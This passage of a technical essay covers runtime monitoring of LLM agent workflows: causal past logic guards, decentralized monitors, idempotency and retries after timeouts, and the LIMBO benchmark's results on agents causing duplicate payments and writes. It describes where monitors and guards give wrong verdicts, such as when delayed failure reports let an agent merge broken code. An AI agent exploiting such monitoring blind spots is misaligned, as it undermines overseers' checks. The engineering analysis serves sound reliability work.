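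The Committer has received the test result, the security clearance and the merge proposal, but the update is still in transit. The latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer is therefore event 3, where the status is "passed" and no failure has followed the pass, so the guard is true and the Committer merges. A monitor that sorted all events by sending time would place the update before the merge decision and block the merge.

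Bollig argues for the causal verdict on the grounds that the Committer can't enforce a rule about a failure it hasn't been notified of. This is convincing for judging whether the Committer behaved properly, because anyone relying on the sorted log would blame the Committer for a network delay.

But the merged code is still broken, and someone responsible for the product will want the failure to count from the moment it happened. Bollig accepts that CPL doesn't replace synchronization, and that a team that wants every check to finish before the merge has to make the workflow wait. Asking the TestRunner for its current status would help less, because another check could fail just after the reply. If failures can come at any time, the team also needs a monitor that reads both agents' logs afterwards and reverts bad merges.

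A guard of this kind also becomes easier to satisfy when reports of failures arrive late. If the channel from the TestRunner delivers a pass quickly and then stalls, the Committer merges more broken code without breaking its rule. A designer who judges agents by what was visible to them therefore has to check separately that the relevant reports reach them in time.

Information can also be "visible" without a model having read it. ZipperGen attaches the monitor's data to every message, and the guard reads that data. In one of Bollig's tests, the first agent in a chain of four stored the result of a coin toss, and the messages down the chain contained only an opaque token. The last agent's guard could still read the result. This is useful for controlling a workflow, but judging whether a model made a reasonable choice would require checking what was in its context.

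### How the monitor works

There is no central monitor. Each lifeline A runs its own, which keeps:

- a vector clock, with the number of events of each lifeline visible to A
- a table with a row for each lifeline, containing the truth value of every subformula at its latest visible event and the values of any variables that other lifelines' guards need
- the truth values at A's own previous event.

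At each event on A, the monitor does the following:

1. If the event is a receive, it compares the message's clock with its own. Wherever the message has the higher count for some lifeline, it copies that lifeline's row from the message. It then keeps the larger of the two counts for every lifeline.
2. It saves the truth values from A's previous event.
3. It adds one to A's own count and updates A's variables.
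4. It evaluates every subformula, starting with the smallest. For `Y φ` it uses the saved value of φ. For `@B(φ)` it looks up φ in B's row. `φ S ψ` is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and `φ S ψ` was true at the previous event.
5. It stores the results in A's row. If the event is a send, it attaches the clock and the table to the message.

The copying in step 1 works because any agent that can see one of B's events can also see all of B's earlier events. A higher count therefore means a newer row, so an old message that arrives late can't overwrite newer information.

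In the code-review example, the Committer's clock has a count of 3 for the TestRunner, and its table has "true" for the TestRunner's condition. The update then arrives with a count of 5 and a row with "false". The Committer never has to reconstruct the TestRunner's history, because the TestRunner evaluates the condition on its own events and sends the result.

Bollig proves that, for every chart M, every event e on a lifeline A and every guard φ, A's monitor has the value "true" for φ just after e exactly when φ holds at e in M. This result holds for every serialization of the causal order. The proof goes through the events in such an order and shows that each row always describes the latest visible event of its lifeline.

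Bollig also formalized the charts, the semantics, the evaluation of formulas, the table updates and the correctness theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, with no gaps or extra axioms. The theorem covers single runs of the algorithm, so it doesn't rule out bugs in the Python implementation. It also doesn't prove that all agents agree on which branch the workflow took, which follows instead from the way ZipperGen derives their programs.

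Most of the design comes from an older logic, PT-DTL, which Sen, Vardhan and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems*. PT-DTL lets a process refer to the latest state it knows of another process, and its monitors attach the necessary values to ordinary messages. Sen and colleagues used PT-DTL to detect violations, while Bollig uses the formulas to choose what the workflow does next.

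### What it costs

Bollig measured the monitor's time per event and the data it adds to each message. These are some of the results:

| Guard | Lifelines | Time per receive | Data per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | 0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 16 conditions, 4 variables | 2 | 0.15 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 16 conditions, 4 variables | 32 | 0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 128 conditions, 128 variables | 8 | 2.90 ms | 58.0 KB |

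The times exclude encoding and sending the messages, but they are tiny compared with a language model call, which usually takes seconds. The amount of data could matter more in a large group of agents, since every message may contain a row for every lifeline. *Distributed runtime verification by past-CTL and the field calculus* (2022) describes monitors that need only one bit per temporal connective, though for a different causal logic.

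Writing the guards may be harder than running them. Bollig gave GPT-6 Astra short descriptions of two workflows, with three attempts at each, and all six final versions passed their tests. In one attempt, the model first put "since" (S) outside the `@` operator, so the formula checked the wrong agent's history. Suppose agent L0's status goes from "passed" to "checking", and a second agent hears from L0 only after the change. `@L0(status ≠ failed S status = passed)` is true for the second agent, because the pass is in L0's history. With S outside `@`, the formula is false, because the second agent never saw the status while it was "passed". The model's own tests exposed the mistake, and the model fixed the formula. Six attempts at two small tasks are weak evidence of how often such mistakes would survive in larger workflows.

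### The refund run in Causal Past Logic

To apply CPL to the refund run, we can give the agent and each tool a lifeline and treat calls and answers as messages. An answer's delivery counts as the agent receiving it. For outside services, the harness would have to fill in the table's rows from the answers it gets.

The verification rule becomes a guard on the agent's decision to request a refund:

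`@Verify(true S result = ok)`

The guard is true if the agent can see an event of the verification tool with the result "ok". At 0 s the agent can't see any event of that tool, so the guard is false and would have stopped the first refund. At 6 s the "ok" is in the context, so the guard allows the second refund. Under this reading of the rule, the model must have the result before the harness sends the refund.

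We can also evaluate the same formula at the payments themselves. It is true at the second payment, because the request for it came after the "ok". It is false at the first payment, at 90 s, because the only agent event in that payment's past is the request at 0 s, even though the identity check had finished 88 seconds earlier. So a causal rule isn't always more lenient than a timeline. It allows the Committer to merge broken code, but it flags a payment that reached a verified customer.

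Whether a guard enforces the single-refund rule depends on whose events it refers to. Suppose the guard is "no payment is visible", `¬@Refund(true S paid)`. At 6 s the agent has received nothing from the payment service, so the guard is true, the agent tries again and the company pays twice. A guard on the agent's own requests, `¬(true S refund_issued)`, would have blocked the second attempt, because an agent can always see its own past. However, it would also block a second attempt when the first had failed.

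CPL can't express rules about the real-time order of effects that don't influence each other. In the refund run, neither the second refund nor the notification is visible from the other. The chart is the same whether the refund comes at 6.2 s and the notification at 6.4 s or the other way round, so every CPL formula has the same value in both cases.

Timestamps are a partial workaround. If each tool records the time of its effect in a variable, the agent can evaluate `@Refund.time < @Notify.time` after both calls have returned. But the result is only as reliable as the two services' clocks, and it comes too late to prevent a violation.

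It is safer to make the agent wait by using `@Refund(true S paid)` as a guard on the notification. In the refund run, this would have delayed the notification until the second refund returned at 7 s. The customer would still not have heard about the payment at 90 s, because a guard is evaluated only when the agent makes a decision, and the agent had already made its last decision by then.

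## Retries and idempotency

In the refund run, the agent wanted one refund but the company paid two. The agent called `refund(order)` again at 6 s because its first call had timed out, so the second call was another try at the same refund. A rule that limits refunds can give different verdicts depending on whether it counts intents, attempts or effects:

- An intent is a single action that the agent wants done, such as refunding this order once.
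- An attempt is one sending of the request for that action.
- An effect is one change in the world that an attempt causes, such as a payment.

The refund run has one refund intent, two attempts and two effects.

Engineers of distributed systems have standard terms for how many effects an intent can have:

| Guarantee | Effects per intent | How a caller can get it |
|---|---|---|
| at-most-once | 0 or 1 | send the request once and never retry |
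| at-least-once | 1 or more | resend the request until the service confirms it |
| exactly-once | 1 | resend until the service confirms, with a service that ignores repeats |

If the caller never retries, a lost request leaves the customer without a refund, but retrying may make the company pay twice. "Exactly-once" means that the effect happens once, though the request may reach the service several times.

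### Three ways to count refunds

The single-refund rule allows at most one refund per order, so its verdict depends on what counts as a refund:

| Situation | Intents | Attempts in the harness's log | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first request is lost and the retry pays | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The refund run | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A client library retries silently after a lost answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The network delivers one request twice | 1 | 1 | 2 |
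| The agent wants a second refund, but the service refuses it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a monitor detects double payments by counting logged attempts. If the first request is lost and the agent retries, the monitor raises a false alarm, because the company paid only once. If a client library retries without logging the retry and both requests succeed, the monitor misses the double payment.

Many client libraries, the code a harness uses to call services, retry by default. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) imitates this with a layer that resends a request up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate-limit replies. These retries aren't shown to the model or recorded in the log of its tool calls. Double delivery, where a service receives the same request twice, is even harder to notice because the library sends one request and gets one successful answer, while the second payment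 appears only in the payment service's ledger.

MCP gives each attempt at a call its own identifier. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses its connection before the answer arrives must send the call again with a new identifier. The July 2026 version removed an earlier mechanism for resuming the connection and collecting missed messages. The server treats the broken connection as a cancellation, but the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) only recommends that it stop work "as soon as practical". If the call issues a refund, for example, the refund may already have gone out when the client sends its second request.

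One intent can also take several MCP requests when nothing has failed. In the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server that needs more information, such as a username, ends the first request by asking for it. The client then repeats the call with that information and a new identifier. A monitor that counts requests would count two calls, although the server completed only one.

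A company should count effects if it wants to protect its money. Li's benchmark does this, and counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Intents are what the company should count if it wants to restrict what the agent decides to do. Counting attempts makes sense for rules about load, such as a limit on requests per minute.

### Idempotent operations

Some operations can run twice without harm. Treat a call as a function f from the state before it to the state after it. The call is idempotent if, for every state s,

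f(f(s)) = f(s).

Setting a ticket's status to "open" is idempotent, but adding a comment is not. In the six simulated services that Li built to test agents, refunding a charge is idempotent, but repeating a call to send an email sends a second email. The payment service in the refund run pays every refund request it receives, so its refunds are not idempotent.

The definition of idempotency covers only a repetition that immediately follows the original call. Suppose an agent sets a ticket to "open" and gets no answer, although the change went through. A colleague then closes the ticket. When the agent retries, it reopens the ticket, even though setting the status is idempotent.

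A retry of f leaves the state alone exactly when the state t that it finds satisfies f(t) = t. Idempotency guarantees this immediately after the first attempt takes effect, because t is then f(s) for some s. Now suppose another operation g runs before the retry. If f commutes with g, so that f(g(s)) = g(f(s)) for every state s, then

f(g(t)) = g(f(t)) = g(t).

Applying f again after g therefore leaves the state unchanged. The same argument works for each further operation, so a retry is harmless if f is idempotent and commutes with every operation that ran in between. The ticket example fails this condition because whether the ticket ends up open or closed depends on which operation runs last.

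The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the colleague had closed the ticket and then reopened it, the retry would have changed nothing.

If the first attempt never took effect, the retry runs f after the other operations instead of before them. The final state is still the same because f commutes with them.

If the first attempt takes effect late, f also has to commute with the operations that run after the retry. For example, the agent's retry opens the ticket at 6 s, the colleague closes it at 60 s, and the first attempt arrives at 90 s and reopens it.

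A harness can use declared read and write sets to check whether two of its own calls commute, but it can't check calls it doesn't know about, such as the colleague's.

A conditional write avoids the problem. The agent asks the service to set the ticket to "open" only if the ticket is still at version 7, and every change raises the version number. If the first attempt worked, or if anyone else has changed the ticket, the service rejects the retry. Using the old status as the condition is weaker, because the status can change and then change back.

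The refused retry leaves the ticket in the right state but gives the agent a different answer from the first attempt. Similarly, the first call to delete a file returns "deleted" and the second returns "not found", so an agent that lost the first answer may conclude that the deletion failed. A monitor can also miss a completed refund. If its atom `refund` requires a successful answer, and the harness records only a timeout followed by "already refunded", the trace contains no refund, so the notification rule holds even if the agent never tells the customer about the payment.

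### MCP's idempotent hint

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can label a tool as idempotent. The documentation for the protocol's C# library defines this hint to mean that repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect on the tool's environment. The definition doesn't cover what the calls return.

A Model Context Protocol blog post from March 2026 gives "Safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a client could conclude from `idempotentHint`. That conclusion is too strong for a tool that sets a ticket's status. The tool fits the hint's definition, at least if "repeatedly" means several times in a row, but a retry can still undo a change someone else made after the first call.

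The hint also doesn't guarantee that the tool is idempotent. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The hint's default is false, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool isn't idempotent. According to the blog post, though, many servers provide no labels, and clients differ in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults.

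The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency and leaves it to client-side developers, who may overlook it or get it wrong. Li wants MCP to define a standard argument for idempotency keys, which would let a server recognize a retry.

### Which rules keep their verdict

Some rules also give the same verdict when a call is repeated in the trace. In temporal logic, consecutive repetition is called stuttering. Two traces are stutter-equivalent if they become identical when we shorten every block of equal neighbouring positions to one position. In the letters used earlier for the refund run, v r r n and v r n are stutter-equivalent. A rule is stutter-invariant if it always gives stutter-equivalent traces the same verdict.

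Lamport argued in the 1980s that specifications should be stutter-invariant, because the number of steps a program takes to do something is an implementation detail. Every formula without a "next" operator has this property. For example, φ U ψ requires φ at every position until ψ holds, and copying one of those positions only adds another at which φ holds.

Conversely, Peled and Wilke proved in 1997 that every stutter-invariant LTL formula is equivalent to one without "next". For example, with one call per position, `F(refund ∧ X notify)` requires that a notification directly follows some refund. This formula is stutter-invariant even though it uses "next", and `F(refund ∧ (refund U notify))` expresses the same rule without it.

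The verification rule and the notification rule contain no "next", so they are stutter-invariant. The single-refund rule accepts v r n but rejects v r r n, so it is not stutter-invariant, and no formula without "next" can express it.

Stutter-invariance doesn't cover retries that are separated from the original call by other calls. The notification rule accepts r n but rejects r n r, because no notification follows the last refund call. If that call is a retry that had no effect, the rejection is a false alarm, because the agent did notify the customer after the only refund that was paid.

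We can test for both kinds of repetition on the rule's minimal automaton, as in the earlier test for swaps. Repeating a call a immediately never changes the verdict exactly when, for every state q that the automaton can reach,

δ(q, aa) = δ(q, a).

This condition has the same form as the definition of idempotency. Allowing repetitions anywhere later in the trace requires a stronger condition, that once *a* has occurred, reading it again never changes the automaton's state. The verification rule meets this stronger condition because the first verification or refund fixes its verdict. The notification rule doesn't, because a repeated refund can move its automaton from "settled" back to "owing".

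| Rule | Immediate repetition | Later repetition |
|---|---|---|
| verification rule | same verdict | same verdict |
| notification rule | same verdict | verdict can change |
| single-refund rule | verdict can change | verdict can change |
| `F close_ticket` | same verdict | same verdict |
| `G ¬delete_account` | same verdict | same verdict |
| `G(refund → X notify)` | verdict can change | verdict can change |

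A rule tolerates later repetitions of every call exactly when its verdict depends only on the order in which the different calls first occur. If it also tolerates every swap, its verdict can depend only on which calls occur at all. `F close_ticket` and `G ¬delete_account` tolerate both repetitions and swaps.

### Idempotency keys

A service can make any operation safe to retry by using idempotency keys. The caller sends a key with each request, and the service uses it to recognize further attempts at the same intent. This typically works as follows:

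1. The caller chooses a key for the intent, saves it and sends it with the first attempt.
2. If the key is new, the service stores it with the request's parameters, does the work, stores the outcome and returns it.
3. If the service already has the key and the parameters match, it returns the stored outcome without doing the work again.
4. If it has the key but the parameters differ, it rejects the request.

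Li's simulated billing service replays and rejects requests in this way, following the payment company Stripe. Rejecting a request that reuses a key with different parameters protects a caller that reuses the key by accident, for example to refund a different amount.

The service has to save the idempotency key and the effect together. If it makes a payment and crashes before it saves the key, a retry will pay again. If a second attempt arrives while the first is still running, the service has to make the second wait or refuse it for the moment.

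Idempotency keys also stop a retry from reopening the closed ticket. The service has already processed a request with the same key, so it leaves the ticket closed and returns the original "ok". That response correctly confirms that the agent's change went through, but the ticket is no longer open, so an agent that needs the current status has to request it separately.

Li proves that a request executes exactly once if it is resent with the same key until the service confirms it, provided that the service executes each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats. An interrupted batch must also resume where it stopped. All copies of the request carry the same key, so at most one has an effect, and the confirmation means that at least one did. This holds even if the first attempt arrives late. Li also proves that checking before a retry isn't always enough in that case.

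Services usually delete old idempotency keys and treat any later retry as a new request, which could affect an agent that resumes a task after several days. Services may also differ on whether they store failures. If a service stores the outcome "insufficient funds", the caller needs a new key to try again once the account has money.

The caller also has to send the same key each time, which language models don't always do. In Li's tests, some duplicates arose because the model sent its first attempt without a key, and others because it changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". Li suggests that the harness keep one key per intent and overwrite any key the model supplies on a retry.

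The harness has to identify which calls are attempts at the same action. It can reuse the original idempotency key for its own automatic retries. But when the model writes `refund(order)` a second time, the request doesn't show whether this is a retry or a new refund.

### Keys made from the content and the time

Some systems avoid this question by computing the key from the request. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use

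k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket).

The payload is the content of the request. A timestamp bucket is a fixed time interval, such as one minute, and all times within it produce the same value. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues don't specify the bucket length.

Their algorithm receives one key and reuses it for its own retries, so those are safe. A retry may not be safe if the harness computes the key again, for example because the model repeats the call in a later turn or the harness has restarted. With one-minute buckets, a first attempt at 12:00:58 and a retry at 12:01:04 fall into different buckets and get different keys, so the company can pay twice.

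A service can also make the opposite error and treat two separate requests as one. If a customer is owed two separate refunds of $5 on one order and the agent issues both within the same minute, the requests have the same key. The service pays the first and returns its stored outcome for the second. The customer receives only $5, even though both calls returned success to the agent.

Longer buckets make it less likely that a retry gets a new key, but more likely that two intended requests merge. If buckets are w seconds long and two identical requests come d seconds apart, with d ≤ w, the probability that they fall into different buckets is d/w, assuming the first is equally likely to come at any point in its bucket. With one-minute buckets and the refund run's gap of six seconds, a retry gets a new key 10% of the time, and two intended refunds merge 90% of the time. With five-minute buckets,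 the figures are 2% and 98%. No length can prevent both errors, because nothing in the key distinguishes a retry from a new intent.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues report that their system as a whole reduced duplicates, but they didn't test it with and without this key, so their results don't show how well the key works.

Hashing the whole payload also gives a retry a different key if the model rewords an email. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that computes the key from selected fields, which could include the recipient and order number but not the text. A call that repeats a key within a set window, 24 hours by default, returns the result of the first execution. If the window starts at that execution, a retry can't fall across a bucket boundary, but a second intended action with the same selected fields won't run until the window ends.

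The outcome of the previous call is a better guide than timing to whether the model intends a retry or a new action. One of the systems that Li tested intercepts a call if an identical earlier call ended in an ambiguous error, such as a timeout. A harness could reuse the original key in that case and issue a new key after a clear success. In the refund run, it would recognize the second refund call as a retry. It would still wrongly issue a new key when a model repeats a successful call because the result has dropped out of its context. *Agent-First Tool API* lists this as one reason that models retry.

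The most reliable idempotency key is one the business assigns, such as a number for each approved refund. If the tool requires that number as an argument, a retry has the same number and a second approved refund has a different one.

### Reading rules over intents

To check a rule over intents or effects instead of attempts, a monitor needs a log with four fields:

| Field | Content | Problem if it is missing |
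|---|---|---|
| intent | one identifier for the action the agent wants | retries look like new refunds |
| attempt | a number for each sending, including a client library's own retries | silent retries don't appear |
| key | the idempotency key sent with the attempt | nobody can check that a retry kept its key |
| outcome | executed, replayed, refused or unknown | a replayed answer looks like a second payment |

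Many logs fall short of this. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no log at all or record only minimal metadata.

A monitor can combine all attempts with the same intent into one event. The refund run then satisfies the single-refund rule because it contains only one refund intent. This result is correct for the agent's intent, but the company still paid twice. Counting intents limits payments only if each intent has at most one effect, which the service must guarantee with idempotency keys or idempotent operations. The single-refund rule on payments therefore splits into a rule that the agent has at most one refund intent per order and a rule that the service makes at most one payment per intent.

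If both refund attempts had carried the same key, the service would have paid the refund by 7 s, when it confirmed the second attempt. The first attempt would have had no effect when it arrived at 90 s, so the run would definitely have satisfied the single-refund rule.

Whether the run satisfies the other two rules would still depend on when the payment happened, because the harness's record doesn't show which attempt triggered it. With p for the payment, the eight serializations of the original run reduce to three: p v n, v p n and v n p. The verification rule fails only in p v n, and the notification rule only in v n p. If the service also marks its answer at 7 s as a new payment instead of a replay, the payment came from the second attempt, which the harness sent after the identity check. That rules out p v n, so the run definitely satisfies the verification rule.

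### Durable execution

The harness itself can also crash partway through a task. Durable-execution engines, such as Temporal, let a program recover by recording the result of every external step, such as a payment request. After a crash, the engine reruns the program's code from the beginning, but supplies the recorded results instead of repeating the completed steps.

This works only if the code between the steps always does the same thing given the same results. A language model may reply differently the second time, so an agent's engine must also record the model's replies. Li describes a system for agents, AgentRewind, which also replays external calls from its log when it returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint.

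The engine can't guarantee that an external step runs only once. If the system crashes after the payment service pays but before the engine records the result, the engine runs the step again. External steps therefore run at least once, unless the developer turns off retries and accepts that some steps may never run.

Replay can also cause a monitor to count the same event twice. If the program's own code sends events to the monitor, it may send them again during a replay, and the monitor will then count one refund request as two. The monitor can avoid this by reading the engine's record of steps instead.

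The engine can build a stable idempotency key from the run's identifier and the step number, since neither changes during a replay. But if the model responds to a timeout by writing `refund(order)` again, as it did at 6 s in the refund run, the engine treats this as a new step with a new key, and the company can still pay twice.

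## Timeouts whose outcome is unknown

At 5 s in the refund run, the harness stops waiting for the payment service and reports a timeout to the model. The model learns only that no answer came in time, which fits three hidden outcomes:

- The payment service never executed the request, perhaps because the network lost it.
- The service made the payment, but its answer got lost.
- The request is still in flight, and the service will make the payment later.

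In the refund run the request was still in flight, but the agent had no way of knowing this at 6 s, when it decided to try again. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out what each possible next step leads to under each hidden outcome. Applied to a refund, their scheme gives the following numbers of payments, provided that the service honours idempotency keys and any second request gets through:

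| Next step | Never executed | Answer lost | Still in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| send again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| send again with no key or a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| send nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues count a retry as justified only if it is safe under every outcome of the first attempt that fits what the agent has seen. Either the service must guarantee that repeating a call with the same key has no further effect, or the agent must have proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. By this standard, the agent's second refund call was unjustified, and would have been even if the network had lost the first request and the customer had been paid only once.

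### Checking before a retry

One remedy is a read-back, in which the agent checks whether the payment went through and resends the request only if it finds no payment. Lecture slides from UT Austin teach this method for GitHub pull requests, where the agent looks for a pull request with the task's marker and creates one only if none exists. The method works when the response was lost, as long as the query shows recent changes. It fails when the original request is still on its way or being processed, because the agent finds nothing and sends the request again.

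Li proves that using queries more cleverly cannot fix this. The proof considers a write that isn't idempotent, accepts no idempotency key and times out at time t₀, and it compares two worlds. In the "absent" world the request never executes, and in the "late" world it executes at t₀ + δ. Queries may lag, so an effect becomes visible only after a further time λ. A policy is any way of choosing the next action from what the agent has observed so far.

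Suppose a policy always completes the task in the absent world within time T of the timeout. Li's proposition is that the policy then always produces a duplicate in the late world, if δ > T + λ. The proof takes four steps:

1. In the absent world, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again, so the policy does this by t₀ + T at the latest.
2. In the late world, every query returns the same result as in the absent world until t₀ + δ + λ, when the effect becomes visible.
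3. The retry comes before that moment. Up to then the agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so it also retries in the late world.
4. The original request executes too, which makes two effects.

The argument holds as long as δ + λ > T, so a slow query makes the problem worse. It also applies to policies that retry only some of the time. If a policy completes the task in 60% of absent worlds, it creates a duplicate in at least 60% of late worlds when the delay is long enough. An agent that relies on queries can therefore avoid these duplicates only by leaving some tasks undone.

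In the refund run, the call timed out at 5 s and the refund was paid at 90 s, so δ was 85 s. The agent retried one second after the timeout. If it had queried the payment ledger just before retrying, it would have found no payment.

A known limit on the delay solves the problem. If no request can execute later than t₀ + Δ, the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ, query once and trust the answer. According to Li, few services document such a limit.

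### Reusing one key

An idempotency key removes the need to find out whether the timed-out request took effect. Li's second proposition is the guarantee described under retries. If the service honours the key, resending the request with that key until the service confirms it gives exactly one effect, even when the first attempt arrives late. The first attempt must include the key, because the service can't match a key added on the retry to the original request that is still in flight.

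### Two runs with the same log

Li's first proposition has a direct consequence for monitors. Suppose the agent in the refund run had queried the ledger before its retry, and compare two versions of that run. In one, the network lost the first refund request. In the other, the request pays at 90 s. The harness records the same events in both:

| Time | Harness log |
|---|---|
| 0 s | refund issued |
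| 5 s | timeout |
| 5.5 s | ledger query: no payment found |
| 6 s | refund issued again |
| 7 s | refund confirmed |

If the single-refund rule counts payments, the first version satisfies it and the second violates it. A monitor that reads only this log has to give both versions the same verdict, because its input is identical in both. If it reports "satisfied", it misses the double payment in the second version, and if it reports "violated", it raises a false alarm on the first. A more expressive logic wouldn't help. The monitor can correctly report only that a violation is possible.

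Later evidence can show whether there were two payments. A ledger query after 90 s, plus any lag, would show both. The payment service could also confirm that the first request had ended without paying. But without a limit on the delay, a ledger that shows no second payment never rules one out, however often the monitor checks it.

A gate has less time, because it must allow or block the retry at 6 s. Blocking it leaves the customer without a refund if the first request was lost, and allowing it refunds the customer twice if the first request is still in flight.

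### The LIMBO benchmark

Li's benchmark, LIMBO, measures how agents behave in these situations. Its six simulated services handle social media posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Twelve task templates describe ordinary office work, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once.

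In most episodes, the benchmark injects one fault into one write. There are twelve fault modes:

- Four are timeouts. The request never executed, executed with its answer lost, executes 90 s after the agent sent it, or executes after a random delay.
- Two are server errors (HTTP 500), one with a hidden effect and one without.
- One is a timeout on a batch of which half went through.
- One is a double delivery, which looks like a normal success to the agent.
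- Four are plain errors with no effect, such as a rate limit or an outage.

The timeouts look identical to the agent. To grade an episode, LIMBO lets any request still in flight complete, then reads a ledger of every effect the services committed. An episode has exactly-once success if every required effect is in place at the end and none happened more often than it should have.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five providers in September 2026. Li chose when faults occurred, so the results show what agents do after a given fault, not how often duplicates occur in deployment.

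### Duplicates by kind of fault

The main experiment pools six frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The two weaker models are GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. GPT-4.1 completed only part of the experiment, so Li leaves it out of the pooled figures.

| What the agent sees | What happened | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
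|---|---|---|---|
| timeout | executed, answer lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| server error | executed | 8% | 47% |
| timeout | executes 90 s after sending | 56% | 70–71% |
| success | delivered and executed twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well after a lost answer because they usually checked whether the request had executed before they retried it. Agents completed the task in 99% of the episodes in which the request had never executed, so the frontier models weren't simply avoiding retries.

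The same habit failed when the request was still in flight. In 297 of these late-effect episodes, the agent retried within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those episodes ended in a duplicate. In another 123, the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and all of them ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of the agents that waited were using queries with a documented lag, and they started counting that lag from the timeout error. If a search lags by two minutes, an effect that happens at 90 s becomes visible at 210 s, so an agent that timed out before 90 s and waits two minutes from then will check before the effect is visible.

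Models differed a good deal here. GPT-6 Astra duplicated in 25% of late-effect episodes and Grok 4.7 in 72%.

On double delivery, all eight models had rates of 74% or 75%. The agent sees a success and has no reason to check, so the rate depends mostly on how many writes in Li's tasks are neither idempotent nor sent with a key.

### The model's share and the contract's share

Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicates each factor explains. One factor is the tool contract, meaning whether a write accepts a key, whether it is idempotent and how well the agent can query its effect. The method fits a statistical model and divides the variance it explains among the factors, averaging over the orders in which one could add them. These are the shares for the eight models:

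| Faults | Model | Tool contract | Fault mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| an immediate query reveals the outcome | 53% | 30% | 18% |
| an immediate query can't reveal it | 8% | 81% | 10% |
| all of these together | 9% | 36% | 56% |

Li planned the pooled analysis in advance and added the split afterwards. The split is more informative, because pooling mixes faults that a careful agent can handle with faults that it can't. But the shares also depend on which models are compared, and choosing a better model matters most if the alternative is weak. In another experiment, which had only frontier models, the model's share on the faults that a query can resolve was 39% and the contract's was 42%.

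When a fault hid a completed or late effect, frontier models duplicated 28% of the non-idempotent writes they could query reliably and 31% of those with a lagging query, but only 13% of those they couldn't query at all. The models trusted the empty result when they had a query, but asked a human operator for help in 87% of episodes when they didn't.

Li concludes that a query that can't detect requests in flight is worse than no query. That may be too general, because LIMBO's simulated operator always knows the truth and answers after 15 minutes, when a request delayed by 90 s has already executed. In a company where nobody answers, or where the operator checks the same ledger after ten seconds, removing the query might not help.

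### Offering keys on every write

In LIMBO's normal setting, only billing charges and posts on one social platform accept idempotency keys. For four models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash), Li let every non-idempotent write accept a key and documented the new parameter, but kept the prompt the same.

| Duplicates | Normal contract | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
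| all episodes with a fault | 28% | 4% |
| request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| double delivery | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes. The remaining duplicates after late effects fit Li's second proposition. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused a duplicate, as did both retries where the agent made up a new key. When the harness attached the keys, exactly-once success reached 99%.

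Keys help only where the service acts on them. *UndoBench* (2026) reports tests in which agents did not receive the response to a write that had succeeded. Simple retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching a key to every write lowered this only to 45%, because only three of the nine endpoints tracked keys. Those three had no duplicates.

A model can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed three models a timeout, the original key and the rules for using it, and in some cases a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the invalid key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt described it as a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. The test covers only four small software tasks and a few phrasings, but its results are a reason to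 keep unneeded keys out of the model's context.

### Waiting for the effect

The other solution is to wait until the request can no longer be in flight. Li tested this with the same four models. When a model repeated a write that had timed out, the harness delayed the repeat until a set time after the original request, plus any documented lag. It then ran the query and sent the repeat only if it found no effect from the original request.

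The delay of the original request was either always 90 s or drawn at random from a heavy-tailed distribution between 40 s and two hours. Half of the random delays that Li drew were at most five minutes, but 18% were over an hour. The times below are average simulated minutes per episode.

| Policy | Exactly-once success, fixed delay | Time | Exactly-once success, random delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
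| no added rule | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | |
| wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| wait 1 hour | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

With the fixed delay, a two-minute wait did slightly better than keys, and it needs no change to the service. The wait works only because two minutes is longer than the true delay, and a harness that waits one minute gains almost nothing.

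With random delays, keys did better than an hour of waiting and took a small fraction of the time. Li also tried an ideal harness that was told when each request would execute and waited until then. It reached 99%, but took 19.5 minutes per episode on average. The exact figures depend on the delay distribution Li chose, and real services may have shorter tails. An engineer who wants to rely on waiting should ask the service's operator for the limit on delays, because past delays don't rule out a longer one.

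### What the harness can and can't fix

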